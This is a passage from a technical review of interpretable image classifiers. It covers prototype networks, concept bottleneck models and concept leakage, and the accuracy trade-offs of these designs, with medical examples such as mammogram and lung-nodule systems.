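| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 1.7% | 82.5% | 82.9% |

The accuracies are for unaltered photographs. The table shows the best of several versions of each network that Sacha and colleagues trained. This selection makes the repair look slightly better than it is, but the improvement for ProtoPNet is too large for selection to explain. The best version of TesNet used only the random rectangles. Giving the new loss term too much weight can reduce accuracy, which fell to 72.4% in one version of ProtoTree.

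Carmichael and colleagues instead limit how much of the image can affect each embedding. Their design, PixPNet, takes its embeddings from an earlier layer of the backbone, where receptive fields are smaller, and highlights the exact receptive field of the best match. The highlighted area therefore contains every pixel that could have affected the similarity. The architecture guarantees this, so it holds under any change to the pixels outside that area, including a deliberate attack.

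PixPNet is less accurate when each match has to depend on a smaller area of the image. With an average receptive field of 9.7% of the image, it identified 75.3% of birds. With 52.5% it identified 79.8%, and with 70.4% it identified 80.1%. Carmichael and colleagues say that PixPNet is the only prototype network that truly locates object parts, but that description fits only the versions with small receptive fields. With a larger field, a user may learn only that the match depended on something in half of the photograph, which is true but not much use.

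At 9.7%, the explanation is more informative. In the test that restores pixels to a random image, PixPNet's ranking recovered the original similarity after 13.0% of the pixels were restored. For the same network, the enlarged map required 84.1%.

### Repairing the meaning

Huang and colleagues tried to train prototypes to be more consistent. Early layers of a backbone preserve the layout of the image better than late ones, so they added a loss term that encourages positions with similar embeddings in an early layer to have similar embeddings in the last layer too. They also let each prototype count only towards its own species. Otherwise, a prototype for the wing of one sparrow species has to avoid matching the nearly identical wing of another, and may drift to a different part.

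Between 56.5% and 72.0% of the repaired network's prototypes were consistent, depending on the backbone, and the network was also more accurate than ProtoPNet. With one backbone, consistency rose from 15.1% to 70.6%. More than half of that gain came before Huang and colleagues added the two main repairs. Simpler changes, such as a different similarity function and a loss that keeps a species' prototypes distinct, had already raised consistency to 52.9%.

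However, Carmichael and colleagues point out that the repaired network omits projection. Its prototypes match the same part of the bird more reliably, but they are no longer tied to real training patches.

A prototype that consistently matches a pelican's beak can still be ambiguous, because the network may be using the beak's colour, its shape or both. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) tried to separate these possibilities by changing a photograph's hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture, one at a time, and measuring how much the similarity fell at the same position. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the strength of each change so that all five moved the embeddings by the same average distance.

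The fall in similarity explains one match. To describe a prototype in general, Nauta and colleagues average the falls over all training photographs and give more weight to those that the prototype matches well. Suppose a prototype has a similarity of 4 to one photograph and loses 1 when the hue changes, and has a similarity of 1 to another and loses nothing. The importance of hue is then

(4 × 1 + 1 × 0)/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

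Without the weights it would be 0.5, because a photograph that doesn't contain the feature would count as evidence that hue is unimportant.

Some results contradicted what a person would guess. One prototype showed webbed feet, but hue mattered far more than shape, and the closest matches from other species were birds with red feet. Another showed a red eye, yet it also matched birds with black eyes, apparently because of the light and dark stripes around them. Four prototypes of a white pelican looked similar but depended on different properties.

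This is better evidence than looking at the patches, because it comes from changing the image and observing the score. But smoothing away texture may also blur shapes, and the method can detect only the properties that someone thought to vary. The five properties don't include the presence of a metal token, for instance. Nauta and colleagues had no correct answers to check the importance scores against, so they compared scores from training and test photographs. They report no significant difference, but the p-values they give are very small, which would normally indicate a significant difference.

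A simpler remedy, which Schlinge and colleagues mention and which also comes from Ma and colleagues, is to describe each prototype with several training patches instead of one. With a single picture of red webbed feet, the network could have used either colour or shape. Several patches of red feet, some webbed and some not, could help by making colour the likelier feature. Extra examples would not have exposed the compression traces, however, because every patch would have looked like an ordinary part of a bird.

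### Which kind of faithfulness survives

ProtoPNet's similarity scores satisfy what Madsen and colleagues call nativeness, because the scores are part of the computation. What they call agreement holds exactly for the step from scores to logits. None of these experiments contradicts either point.

An explanation is less causally faithful when it includes the rectangle. In ProtoPNet, changing the background can reduce the similarity by almost a quarter, although a user who trusts the rectangle would expect no change. Training the network to ignore the background or limiting its receptive field can largely fix this problem.

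Semantic faithfulness is the harder problem. A prototype's picture serves as its label, so it has to show accurately what the score measures. Projection ties the picture to a real training patch, but it can't guarantee that a person will notice the property that made the embeddings similar. Coverage has the same weakness, because even a complete list of prototypes explains little if people misread the pictures. Such a list is practical for Schlinge and colleagues' ProtoPNet, where 99.3% of the final layer's weights were zero, leaving about 14 prototypes per species.

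When a prototype network matches a bird's head to a stomach, a viewer can see that something is wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues are more concerned about medical images, where such mistakes are harder to spot. A radiologist could trust the network's record of which training scan a patch was compared with and how much the comparison added to the logit. But to find out whether the patches matched because of a clouded lung or because of how a hospital saves its files, someone would have to change the scan and run the network again.

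## Do the named concepts mean what their labels say?

Unlike a prototype, a concept has a name, so a radiologist who reads "bone spur" knows what to look for on the X-ray. But the label predictor receives a number instead of the name, and the number can carry information that the name doesn't describe, a problem called leakage.

Suppose a model has to tell tigers from zebras using a single concept, "striped". The encoder gives tigers a score of 0.8 and zebras a score of 0.9. A user reads both scores as "striped", which is true of both animals and so doesn't help tell them apart. The label predictor can still separate them by computing a zebra logit of 100 × score − 85. The logit is −5 for tigers and 5 for zebras, so the model assigns a 0.7% probability of "zebra" to tigers and 99.3% to zebras.

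Correcting a concept score can then make the prediction wrong. If a user sees a tiger's stripes and raises the stripes score from 0.8 to 1, the logit becomes 15 and the model labels the tiger a zebra.

### Measuring leakage

Mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Let C be a concept's true value, Ĉ the model's score for it, and Y the right answer. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the condition for task leakage as

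I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

which means that the score reveals more about the answer than the concept's true value would. If tigers and zebras are equally common, the true value of "striped" gives 0 bits of information about the animal, because it is always "yes". The score gives 1 bit, which is enough to settle the question.

Inter-concept leakage occurs when the score for one concept carries more information about another concept than the first concept's true value does, i.e. I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). In the example, the "striped" score also shows whether the animal has a mane.

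In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025) introduced a score for each form of leakage. The task leakage score is the excess information, I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y), divided by the total uncertainty about the answer, with negative results counted as zero. The "striped" concept scores 1, the maximum. Researchers can only estimate these quantities for real models because concept scores are continuous.

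### Early demonstrations

If a concept score contained only information about its concept, a model using that score alone could predict no better than one given the concept's true value. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested this on the knee X-rays from Koh and colleagues' study, using one of the ten concepts at a time. Predictors given the true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80 in the severity grade, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. The single score must have carried a lot of other information about the grade.

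Models trained independently or sequentially did roughly as well as the true concept, which makes sense because their encoders aren't trained on the grade. Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only method that works as intended. But even with independent training, their saliency map for the bird concept "leg colour" didn't highlight the leg. They acknowledge that the maps may be at fault. However, the annotations give all birds of a species the same leg colour, so an encoder could also learn to infer the leg colour from the species.

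Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that concept scores leak information about the task even when the encoder is trained without the task labels. Their model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no", and a predictor that used those values could only guess. When they trained the encoder first and then fitted a predictor to its scores, the predictor was right 69% of the time.

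This happens because the probability assigned to "is a 4" depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Some digits look slightly more like a 4 than others, so their probabilities preserve some of the layout of the data. The "is a 4" probability was strongly correlated (−0.72) with the direction in which the images varied most, and that direction alone could distinguish odd digits from even ones 86% of the time.

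A concept score can predict the answer well even when the concept itself is unrelated to the answer. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a score for "increased tremors" that predicts Parkinson's disease. Even if the score predicts well, users can't conclude that tremors and the disease are correlated in the data.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested whether a residual channel, which carries extra information in unnamed values, keeps that information out of the named concepts. In their task, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three unrelated properties were present, but the model had annotations for only two of them. Predicting the answer from the true values of those two gave an AUC of 0.875, while a jointly trained model reached 0.999. When they added an unnamed value for the missing property, it didn't reliably represent that property, and the two named scores still contained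 information about it.

### Whether training creates a bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that these results follow from the training objective. The concept loss encourages each score to contain all the information about its concept but doesn't penalise any additional information. A score could even encode the whole image and still satisfy the loss.

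Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds the missing penalty. The penalty is based on I(Z; X | C), the information that a concept's score Z contains about the input X beyond the concept's true value C. For a yes-or-no concept, it amounts to the squared distance between the score and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. It would pull the scores for both tigers and zebras towards 3. The encoder also adds random noise to the scores, which makes small remaining differences harder to use.

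Almudévar and colleagues tested this by leaving some properties of each image out of the concept list. They then measured how much the concept scores reduced uncertainty about those properties, beyond what the true concepts already revealed. One task was to name the shape of an object in a simple computer-generated room, with the colours of the floor and walls left out, and another was to identify birds with about half of the concept groups left out.

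| Model | Withheld information, shapes | Accuracy, shapes | Withheld information, birds | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 18.1% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Weak penalty | 2.5% | 100% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium penalty | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The ordinary bottleneck removed none of the withheld information on birds. On shapes, it removed more than half but kept information about the object's orientation, which has no bearing on its shape. The penalty works very well on the computer-generated images but only modestly on photographs.

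With the weak penalty, the model identifies the shape correctly every time, even though the concepts support an accuracy of only about 30%. Its scores must therefore carry additional information about shape. The leakage measure still fell to 2.5% because it covers floor and wall colours but not shape. So a low figure for a few chosen properties doesn't show that a model has stopped leaking.

Corrections were more reliable with the penalty. In ordinary bottlenecks, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error, as in the tiger example. Models with a weak or medium penalty responded best to corrections on birds and on a collection of everyday photographs. The designs hardly differed on animal photographs, where there was little leakage in any model.

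### Why random concepts can be accurate

Leakage also explains why meaningless concepts can produce accurate models. Schmalwasser and colleagues start from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Projecting an embedding onto a random direction means multiplying its entries by random weights and adding the products to get a score. According to the lemma, the scores for enough random directions nearly preserve the distances between the embeddings in a collection.

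The number of directions needed depends mainly on how many ways the embeddings really vary, and only weakly on how many entries they have. In the simplest case, the embeddings all lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions. Each embedding can then be written as a = Uz, where z is a list of m numbers and U is a fixed matrix. If P contains the random weights, the concept scores are c = Pa = PUz. As long as there are at least m scores, one can almost always solve for z and rebuild the embedding:

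a = U(PU)⁺c,

where (PU)⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the matrix that undoes the multiplication by PU. If embeddings with 512 entries varied in only 20 independent directions, 20 random concepts would be enough. A label predictor that is just a weighted sum can include this step in its weights and then classify the embedding as the original network did. Real embeddings don't lie exactly in a small flat subspace, so in practice the recovery is approximate.

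Schmalwasser and colleagues tested concept layers made of random directions on photographs of 100 kinds of object. As they added more directions, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck, and a decoder became better at rebuilding the embeddings from the scores. Layers built from real concepts did only marginally better than layers with the same number of random directions. The pattern was similar for birds.

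Hard concepts, which pass on only "yes" or "no", don't completely prevent this. Mahinpei and colleagues split images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 at random and treated the side each image fell on as a concept. With 100 such concepts, a predictor could tell odd digits from even 92.4% of the time using the soft scores and 78.3% of the time using the yes-or-no values. The second result isn't leakage by the definition above, because the true values of the random concepts themselves carry the information. But it shows that a long list of yes-or-no answers can identify an image even when none of the answers means anything to a person.

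### Two causes of wrong concepts

A concept layer can also represent the concepts themselves incorrectly. Schmalwasser and colleagues studied this in post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which add a concept layer to a frozen backbone. Their 36-class task used computer-generated images, each showing one object with a shape, a colour and a texture, so they knew every true concept.

One study compared two ways of predicting the class from a model's concepts. The first was the usual method, a predictor trained on the model's own concept scores, and the second was a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right. If the concepts match their names, both should work.

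| How the concept layer was trained | Concepts right | Accuracy, trained predictor | Accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% of labels randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
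| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained predictor was almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy did not reveal any problem with the concepts. With labels from Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a written description, the fixed rule did little better than guessing. The 85% in that row is probably misleading, because Grounding DINO often failed to detect concepts that were present, and a layer that nearly always predicts "absent" is right about most concepts in most images.

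The second row shows the effect of a shift between datasets. A layer that learns "striped" from abstract patterns may respond to a feature that doesn't distinguish striped objects in the task. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose checking for this by training a classifier to tell from the embeddings which dataset an image came from. If its error rate is ε, their measure of the shift is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 1.8 if it is wrong 5% of the time. The measure correlated closely (above 0.9) with the concept layer's drop in performance on the new images. It needs no concept labels for the task, so a hospital could run the check before trusting concepts learned from someone else's scans. The method assumes that the concept has the same definition in both datasets.

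Systematic labelling errors cause the failures in the last three rows, while the random errors in the third row largely cancelled out. For a simple concept layer, errors cancel out when the average of

(machine label − true label) × embedding entry

is zero for every entry of the embedding. Labelling every sky as cloudy breaks this condition, because the errors are correlated with the entries that respond to sky.

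Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest using this correlation to rank labelling models, but their results make that look unreliable. Grounding DINO ranks first because it had the lowest average correlation (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), yet its concepts were almost useless with the fixed rule. The correlation doesn't reflect how large the errors are. Computing it also requires true labels, which people who use machine labels usually don't have.

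Accurate concepts don't prevent leakage either. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the trained predictor used information beyond the concepts even when the concept layer made no mistakes.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concept scores leak extra information but argues that this is not always a fault, because a model with an incomplete set of concepts, such as the bird model with only 22, needs that information to be accurate.

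On this account, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. Let R be the part of the model's internal values that stays the same when a user corrects a concept. Sufficiency requires that

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C),

so that R contains everything in the input that helps to predict the answer and is missing from the concepts. Localisation requires that the information about each concept sits in the part that a correction overwrites. In the tiger example, the score that a user overwrites also holds the information about the species, so the correction destroys it. If a separate value held that information, the user could correct "striped" without turning the tiger into a zebra.

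To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the error in the answer when every concept has its true value. Under simplifying assumptions, minimising this term is the same as maximising I(Y; R | C). No comparable term encourages localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that localisation arises anyway, because when a network receives a concept's true value in a known place, using that value is simpler than encoding the concept again elsewhere.

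Some evidence suggests that named concepts can mean what their labels say. In one experiment, an ordinary network was trained without a concept loss, but with an added term that replaced 22 of its internal values with true concepts during training. The trained network responded to corrections, and the 22 values predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81. The added term also made several designs respond to corrections when they had barely done so before. For concept embeddings, it lengthened training by only about 10%.

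The design still matters. On animal photographs with only 9 of 85 concepts, a jointly trained bottleneck with the new term was more accurate than an independently trained one until someone corrected its concepts. The corrections lowered its accuracy because they erased the extra information, which the model had no separate place to store.

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that nobody has shown leaky models to be less interpretable. The bird model with 500 unnamed values predicts its concepts about as well as the strict one does (an AUC of 0.937 against 0.939), and critics rarely say which other test it should fail. An obvious candidate is coverage, Madsen and colleagues' term for the share of the prediction that the labelled quantities account for. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions when the concepts are incomplete. That seems to confuse whether the concepts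 are enough to predict the right species with whether they determine the species predicted. A strict bottleneck's yes-or-no concepts fully determine its prediction even when it is wrong, whereas the leaky model's concepts do not.

### Shortcuts and benign leakage

Other critics say leakage is unsafe because it lets the label predictor use shortcuts and can make corrections much less effective on data unlike the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga calls these concerns legitimate and doesn't try to disprove them, arguing that shortcuts are a problem for deep networks in general.

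Shortcuts are a general problem, but this one is hard to set aside because of how benign leakage is defined. In the chest X-rays from Zech and colleagues' study, pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than at the other. If the list of lung concepts is incomplete, knowing the hospital helps to predict pneumonia even when the concepts are known. The metal token identifies the hospital, so the information it adds about pneumonia is part of I(Y; X | C). Sufficiency therefore requires the model to keep that information, and the added loss rewards the model for doing so.

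The usual tests wouldn't reveal this. On new scans from the same two hospitals, the model would be accurate, and it could also predict the concepts correctly and respond well to corrections. At a third hospital, the unnamed values could mislead it. A strict bottleneck gives the token fewer ways to affect the prediction, although the encoder could still learn to use the token when predicting "lung opacity". Koh and colleagues found some protection of this kind when they shuffled the backgrounds in bird images.

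Espinosa Zarlenga's case for the more accurate model is strong when the stakes are low and the concepts are incomplete. In a hospital, the unnamed values need separate tests on data from outside that hospital, as an ordinary network would. Debot and Marra's method of fixing the residual channel at a constant value can show how often the answer depends on that channel, but not whether the channel carries a lung feature or a metal token.

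### Hard concepts and leakage penalties

The simplest remedy for leakage is to round each score to "yes" or "no" before the label predictor sees it. The tiger's 0.8 and the zebra's 0.9 both become 1, so the label predictor can't use the difference. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that on artificial data whose concepts carry no information about the answer, rounding brought accuracy down to about 50%, as it should. In a similar check with shuffled concept labels, described in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), models with hard (yes-or-no) concepts stayed at or near chance, while Label-Free CBM, which uses continuous scores, was almost as accurate as with the real labels. When Label-Free CBM received the true concepts instead of its own scores, its accuracy fell sharply.

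Rounding lowers accuracy when the concepts are incomplete. In Almudévar and colleagues' experiments, two designs that use hard concepts and model how the concepts depend on one another identified 75.5% and 73.5% of the birds, compared with 77.6% for the ordinary bottleneck. On the artificial shapes, accuracy fell from 100% to 29.7% with both designs, but both responded better to corrections than the ordinary bottleneck did. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes an earlier attempt to recover the lost accuracy by adding a side channel that is also limited to yes-or-no values.

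Training can penalise leakage while keeping the concept scores continuous. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) presents f-CBM, which takes this approach for inputs that combine an image with text. Its extra loss squares the task leakage score without first setting negative values to zero, so it penalises a concept score for revealing too little about the answer as well as too much.

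The model also replaces each weight in the label predictor with a learned curve. With a single weight, raising a concept score from 0.1 to 0.2 must change a logit by as much as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9. If that is wrong, the encoder may distort the scores to compensate. A curve reduces the need for this distortion, and users can still plot it to see how a concept affects each class.

Moreau and colleagues give an example from a model that sorts news articles into sport, music, food and technology. Early in training, the score for "athletic performance" was higher for sports articles, as expected, but it also separated food articles from music and technology articles. By the end of training, the scores for food, music and technology articles had nearly merged.

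The table compares f-CBM with other designs on the news articles and on photographs of 15 bird species paired with written descriptions, using the larger of two backbones.

| Model | News accuracy | News task leakage | Bird accuracy | Bird task leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 98.5% | – | 95.8% | – |
| Independent training | 97.9% | 0.025 | 72.3% | 0.025 |
| Label-Free CBM | 98.3% | 0.271 | 76.7% | 0.086 |
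| f-CBM | 98.2% | 0.004 | 85.3% | 0.045 |

On news, f-CBM leaked very little and lost almost no accuracy. On birds, it was much more accurate than the other bottleneck models, but it leaked more than the independently trained model and was still 10.5 percentage points less accurate than the network without a bottleneck. As Moreau and colleagues corrected concepts in the news models with the smaller backbone, only f-CBM kept improving. The independently trained model improved at first and then slipped slightly, and Label-Free CBM barely changed.

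The correction results are stronger evidence than the leakage scores, because the training loss directly targets the leakage scores. Those scores also measure leakage in only one concept at a time. The random-concept experiments show that information can be spread over many concept scores, and the news model has 195 of these, so small amounts of leakage in each could add up.

A language model wrote the list of news concepts, and CLIP and a text model set each concept's "true" value by measuring how similar the image and the text were to the concept's name. Moreau and colleagues used these values both to train f-CBM and to correct it. If the values for "athletic performance" were systematically high for any article that mentions a stadium, including one about a concert, f-CBM would learn the mistake and the corrections would repeat it.

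## What do these designs cost in accuracy, and do they help the people who use them?

An explanation that is only partly faithful could still be worth having if it reduces accuracy only slightly and helps people make better decisions. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Most of her evidence comes from tables of named measurements, such as a defendant's age and number of past offences.

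The COMPAS score requires more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules predicted arrests about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand, so this comparison is weak evidence about complex machine learning models. But she also reports that standard and interpretable machine learning methods are about equally accurate at predicting reoffending.

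Interpretable models can also lead to better ones. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Her team improved performance more by studying the models, because this exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

### The Rashomon argument

Rudin explains such results with the Rashomon set, the collection of almost equally accurate models that Donnelly and colleagues later used to edit prototype networks. A finite dataset is usually not enough to identify one best model. With 1,000 test cases, chance typically shifts a measured accuracy of 85% by about one percentage point. The set can therefore include many models that make different predictions. The larger and more varied it is, the more likely it is to include functions that a simple model can approximate,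 and so to include a simple model. Rudin suspects that these sets are often large, because very different methods, such as random forests and neural networks, often perform similarly on the same data.

This makes an accurate, readable model likely but doesn't prove that one exists, and finding it can be hard. CORELS, the algorithm that produced the three rules, minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

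With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to exclude most of them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

The argument is much weaker for images and text. A simple model of tabular data is usually readable because each input has a name. A short formula over pixels would mean nothing to a radiologist, and Rudin agrees that using few pixels is not a sensible measure of interpretability. She also accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, so the accurate models for photographs may all be deep networks. For text, a model that counts a few words is readable but ignores their order. Even a very large Rashomon set can therefore lack a model that a person could follow from input to answer.

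For images, Rudin relies instead on the example of prototype networks such as ProtoPNet, which she helped design. She describes these networks as about as accurate as the ordinary networks they build on. But ProtoPNet keeps an opaque backbone, so even if it matched the ordinary networks exactly, that would show only that making the last steps readable doesn't reduce accuracy.

### Matched comparisons on photographs

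Chen and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy by training ProtoPNet and a plain network on the same cropped bird photographs, using six backbones. The table gives the average accuracy over three training runs.

| Backbone | Plain network | ProtoPNet | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | −3.1 |
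| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | −2.1 |

ProtoPNet was more accurate with the two weakest backbones and less accurate with the others, although the difference for DenseNet-121 is so small that it could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues call the results comparable, which is fair for bird photographs. But with ResNet-152, the share of misidentified birds rose from 18.5% to 22.0%, or almost a fifth more mistakes, and an increase of that size would matter in cancer screening.

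Comparing models with the same backbone isolates the effect of the prototype layer, but a hospital would want to compare the best model of each kind. The best plain network reached 82.3% accuracy and the best ProtoPNet reached 80.2%. Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes would apply to the plain VGG networks but not to the plain ResNet-34, because no single ProtoPNet matched its accuracy.

For 196 models of car, Chen and colleagues report a difference of at most 3 percentage points between ProtoPNet and the plain networks.

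ProtoPNet's highest accuracies come from ensembles, which add up the logits of three ProtoPNets with different backbones. Ensembles reached 84.8% on cropped birds and 91.4% on cars, close to some of the best deep networks of the time. On uncropped birds, three networks that scored 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7% alone reached 80.8% together, while the best competing network in the comparison reached 86.5%. Plain networks usually improve when combined too, so these figures don't show that using prototypes has no effect on accuracy. Ensembles also make the explanation longer, because three networks with ten prototypes per species have 30 per species in total.

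Koh and colleagues compared their concept bottlenecks with an ordinary network that had no access to the concept annotations. They also trained a network that predicts the concepts as a side task but does not have to compute its answer from them. This second network is a fairer comparison because it learns from the same annotations as the bottlenecks. On knees, its error was 0.425, about the same as the 0.418 of the best bottlenecks. On birds, it misidentified 16.2%. The jointly trained bottleneck misidentified 3.7 percentage points more, a larger gap than the 2.4 points in the usual comparison with the ordinary network.

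More recent results also depend heavily on the task. Almudévar and colleagues' ordinary bottleneck was as accurate as a plain network on birds. Moreau and colleagues' f-CBM was nearly as accurate as a plain network on news articles, but much less accurate on birds with written descriptions.

Schlinge and colleagues retrained three prototype networks on the same backbone, ResNet-50. PIP-Net was the most accurate on both birds (74.0%) and cars (85.8%). ProtoPNet reached 70.2% and 82.6%, and ProtoPool reached 67.3% and 83.3%. Without a plain network for comparison, these results can't show how much accuracy the prototypes lose, but they do show how much the training setup matters. Schlinge and colleagues expected lower accuracy because they departed from the original training procedures, and their ProtoPNet scored about eight or nine points lower on birds than Chen and colleagues' versions with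 other ResNets. That difference is larger than any in the table above, so accuracy figures from separate papers are a poor guide to how much accuracy a design loses.

Elhadri and colleagues conclude from their survey that prototype networks are not yet competitive with black boxes in accuracy. They think one cause is that the networks compare an image with a fixed number of parts, and don't capture how often a part occurs or how the parts are arranged. They also list practical drawbacks. Training has many settings to tune, predictions are often slower, and two training runs can produce different prototypes. Most backbones are also designed for images 224 pixels wide, whereas a mammogram has millions of pixels.

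### Breast lesions

Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, including Rudin, adapted ProtoPNet to mammograms in *IAIA-BL* (2021). They first tried ProtoPNet unchanged. It was accurate on validation images but relied on medically irrelevant parts of the scan.

Barnett and colleagues had 1,136 images of breast masses from 484 patients at Duke University Health System. Their system looks at a region that a radiologist has already marked and classifies the margin, or edge, of the mass as one of three types. A spiculated margin has spikes radiating outwards and suggests cancer, a circumscribed margin is sharply defined and suggests a benign mass, and an indistinct margin has a fuzzy border. They left out 620 masses whose margins were obscured or of a rare type, and used 78 of the remaining 516 for testing.

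To keep the prototypes on the lesion, a radiologist marked the relevant part of the margin on 30 images, and an extra loss term penalises a prototype for matching anything outside the marked area. For images without these marks, the penalty applies to matches outside the lesion. The network also averages the best 9 of 196 positions for each prototype instead of keeping only the best match, which makes training more stable.

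The finished model has 11 prototypes. It combines their similarities to the image into a raw score for each of three margin types, then predicts malignancy from those scores alone. Each additional point raises the logit for malignancy by 0.06 for a spiculated margin, and lowers it by 0.16 for a circumscribed margin and by 0.10 for an indistinct one.

| | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | Plain VGG-16 | Radiologists |
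|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, margin type | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 | – |
| AUC, malignancy | 0.84 | – | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Highlighted pixels inside the lesion | 94% | 51% | 45–53% | – |
| Highlighted pixels on the relevant part of the margin | 41% | 24% | 21–24% | – |

The two figures for VGG-16 in the last rows come from different saliency maps.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that IAIA-BL classifies margins as well as a black box. The averages support this, but the test set is too small to rule out a meaningful difference. For malignancy, which they tested on 75 images, the 95% confidence interval is 0.74 to 0.94 for IAIA-BL and 0.82 to 0.93 for the plain network. The radiologists had more information than the model but worked on ordinary monitors instead of medical ones.

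The improvement in location is much larger. However, Barnett and colleagues measured it with the same kind of enlarged similarity map that Xu-Darme and colleagues found unreliable, and the training loss directly penalised that map for highlighting anything outside the marked area. The 94% therefore shows that the map stays on the lesion, but not that pixels elsewhere have no effect on the score. Testing that would require changing those pixels and checking whether the score changes.

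The malignancy prediction would probably not change a patient's treatment. Radiologists recommend a biopsy for any lesion with more than a 2% chance of being malignant, so predictions of 5% and 95% would both lead to a biopsy. Barnett and colleagues therefore present the system as an aid that shows its reasoning about the margin. They trained and tested it on patients from one health system and left studies with radiologists to future work. Testing it on patients from elsewhere matters because Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network also looked accurate until they tried it on scans from another hospital.

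### Lung nodules

A radiologist who sees two matched patches in IAIA-BL still has to work out what they have in common. Gallée (2025), in *Proto-Caps*, reduces this problem by tying each prototype to a named attribute. The system rates the malignancy of lung nodules, which are small growths visible on a CT scan, in three steps:

1. The network computes a vector of 16 numbers for each of eight attributes that radiologists use, such as roundness, spiculation and the sharpness of the margin.
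2. For each attribute, it finds the nearest prototype. Every prototype comes with a picture of a training nodule and that nodule's rating for the attribute, which becomes the predicted rating.
3. It joins the eight nearest prototype vectors together and computes a malignancy rating from them.

The user might therefore see that the model rated spiculation as 4 out of 5 because the nodule's spiculation resembled that of a particular training nodule. The picture is less closely tied to the computation than in ProtoPNet, because the recommended version finds the nearest training nodule without moving the prototype onto it. Moving it would have made the link closer with almost no effect on accuracy (93.3% against 93.1% with 16 numbers per attribute).

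Proto-Caps requires far more expert labelling than IAIA-BL. The main dataset, LIDC-IDRI, includes ratings of malignancy and all eight attributes, and Gallée used only nodules that at least three radiologists had identified.

The 93.1% is higher than the published results for three black boxes, which ranged from 77.0% to 92.3%. A three-dimensional version of Proto-Caps reached 94.3%, compared with 80.7% to 96.4% for the black boxes. But these figures come from separate papers, and in the three-dimensional case the data were also prepared and scored differently. The measure is also lenient, because a rating counts as correct if it is within one point of the right answer on a five-point scale. A prediction of 3 is therefore correct when the answer is 2, 3 or 4. The right answer itself comes from radiologists' ratings instead of a biopsy, so the model could score well by repeating their mistakes.

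Gallée made a more informative comparison within the study by adding vectors that didn't correspond to any attribute, much like the residual channel in a hybrid concept model. Accuracy fell to between 78.9% and 90.4%, depending on the number of vectors. Restricting the model to the eight attributes therefore didn't reduce its accuracy on this task, perhaps because the radiologists who rated malignancy were judging the same attributes.

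Gallée also tested whether the explanation reflects the decision, by using the correctness of the attributes to predict whether the malignancy rating would be correct. These predictions were right 94.1% of the time, which Gallée describes as a strong relationship. But if the model's ratings are correct in about 93% of cases, always guessing "correct" would do almost as well. The model's design is better evidence, because the malignancy rating depends only on the chosen prototypes.

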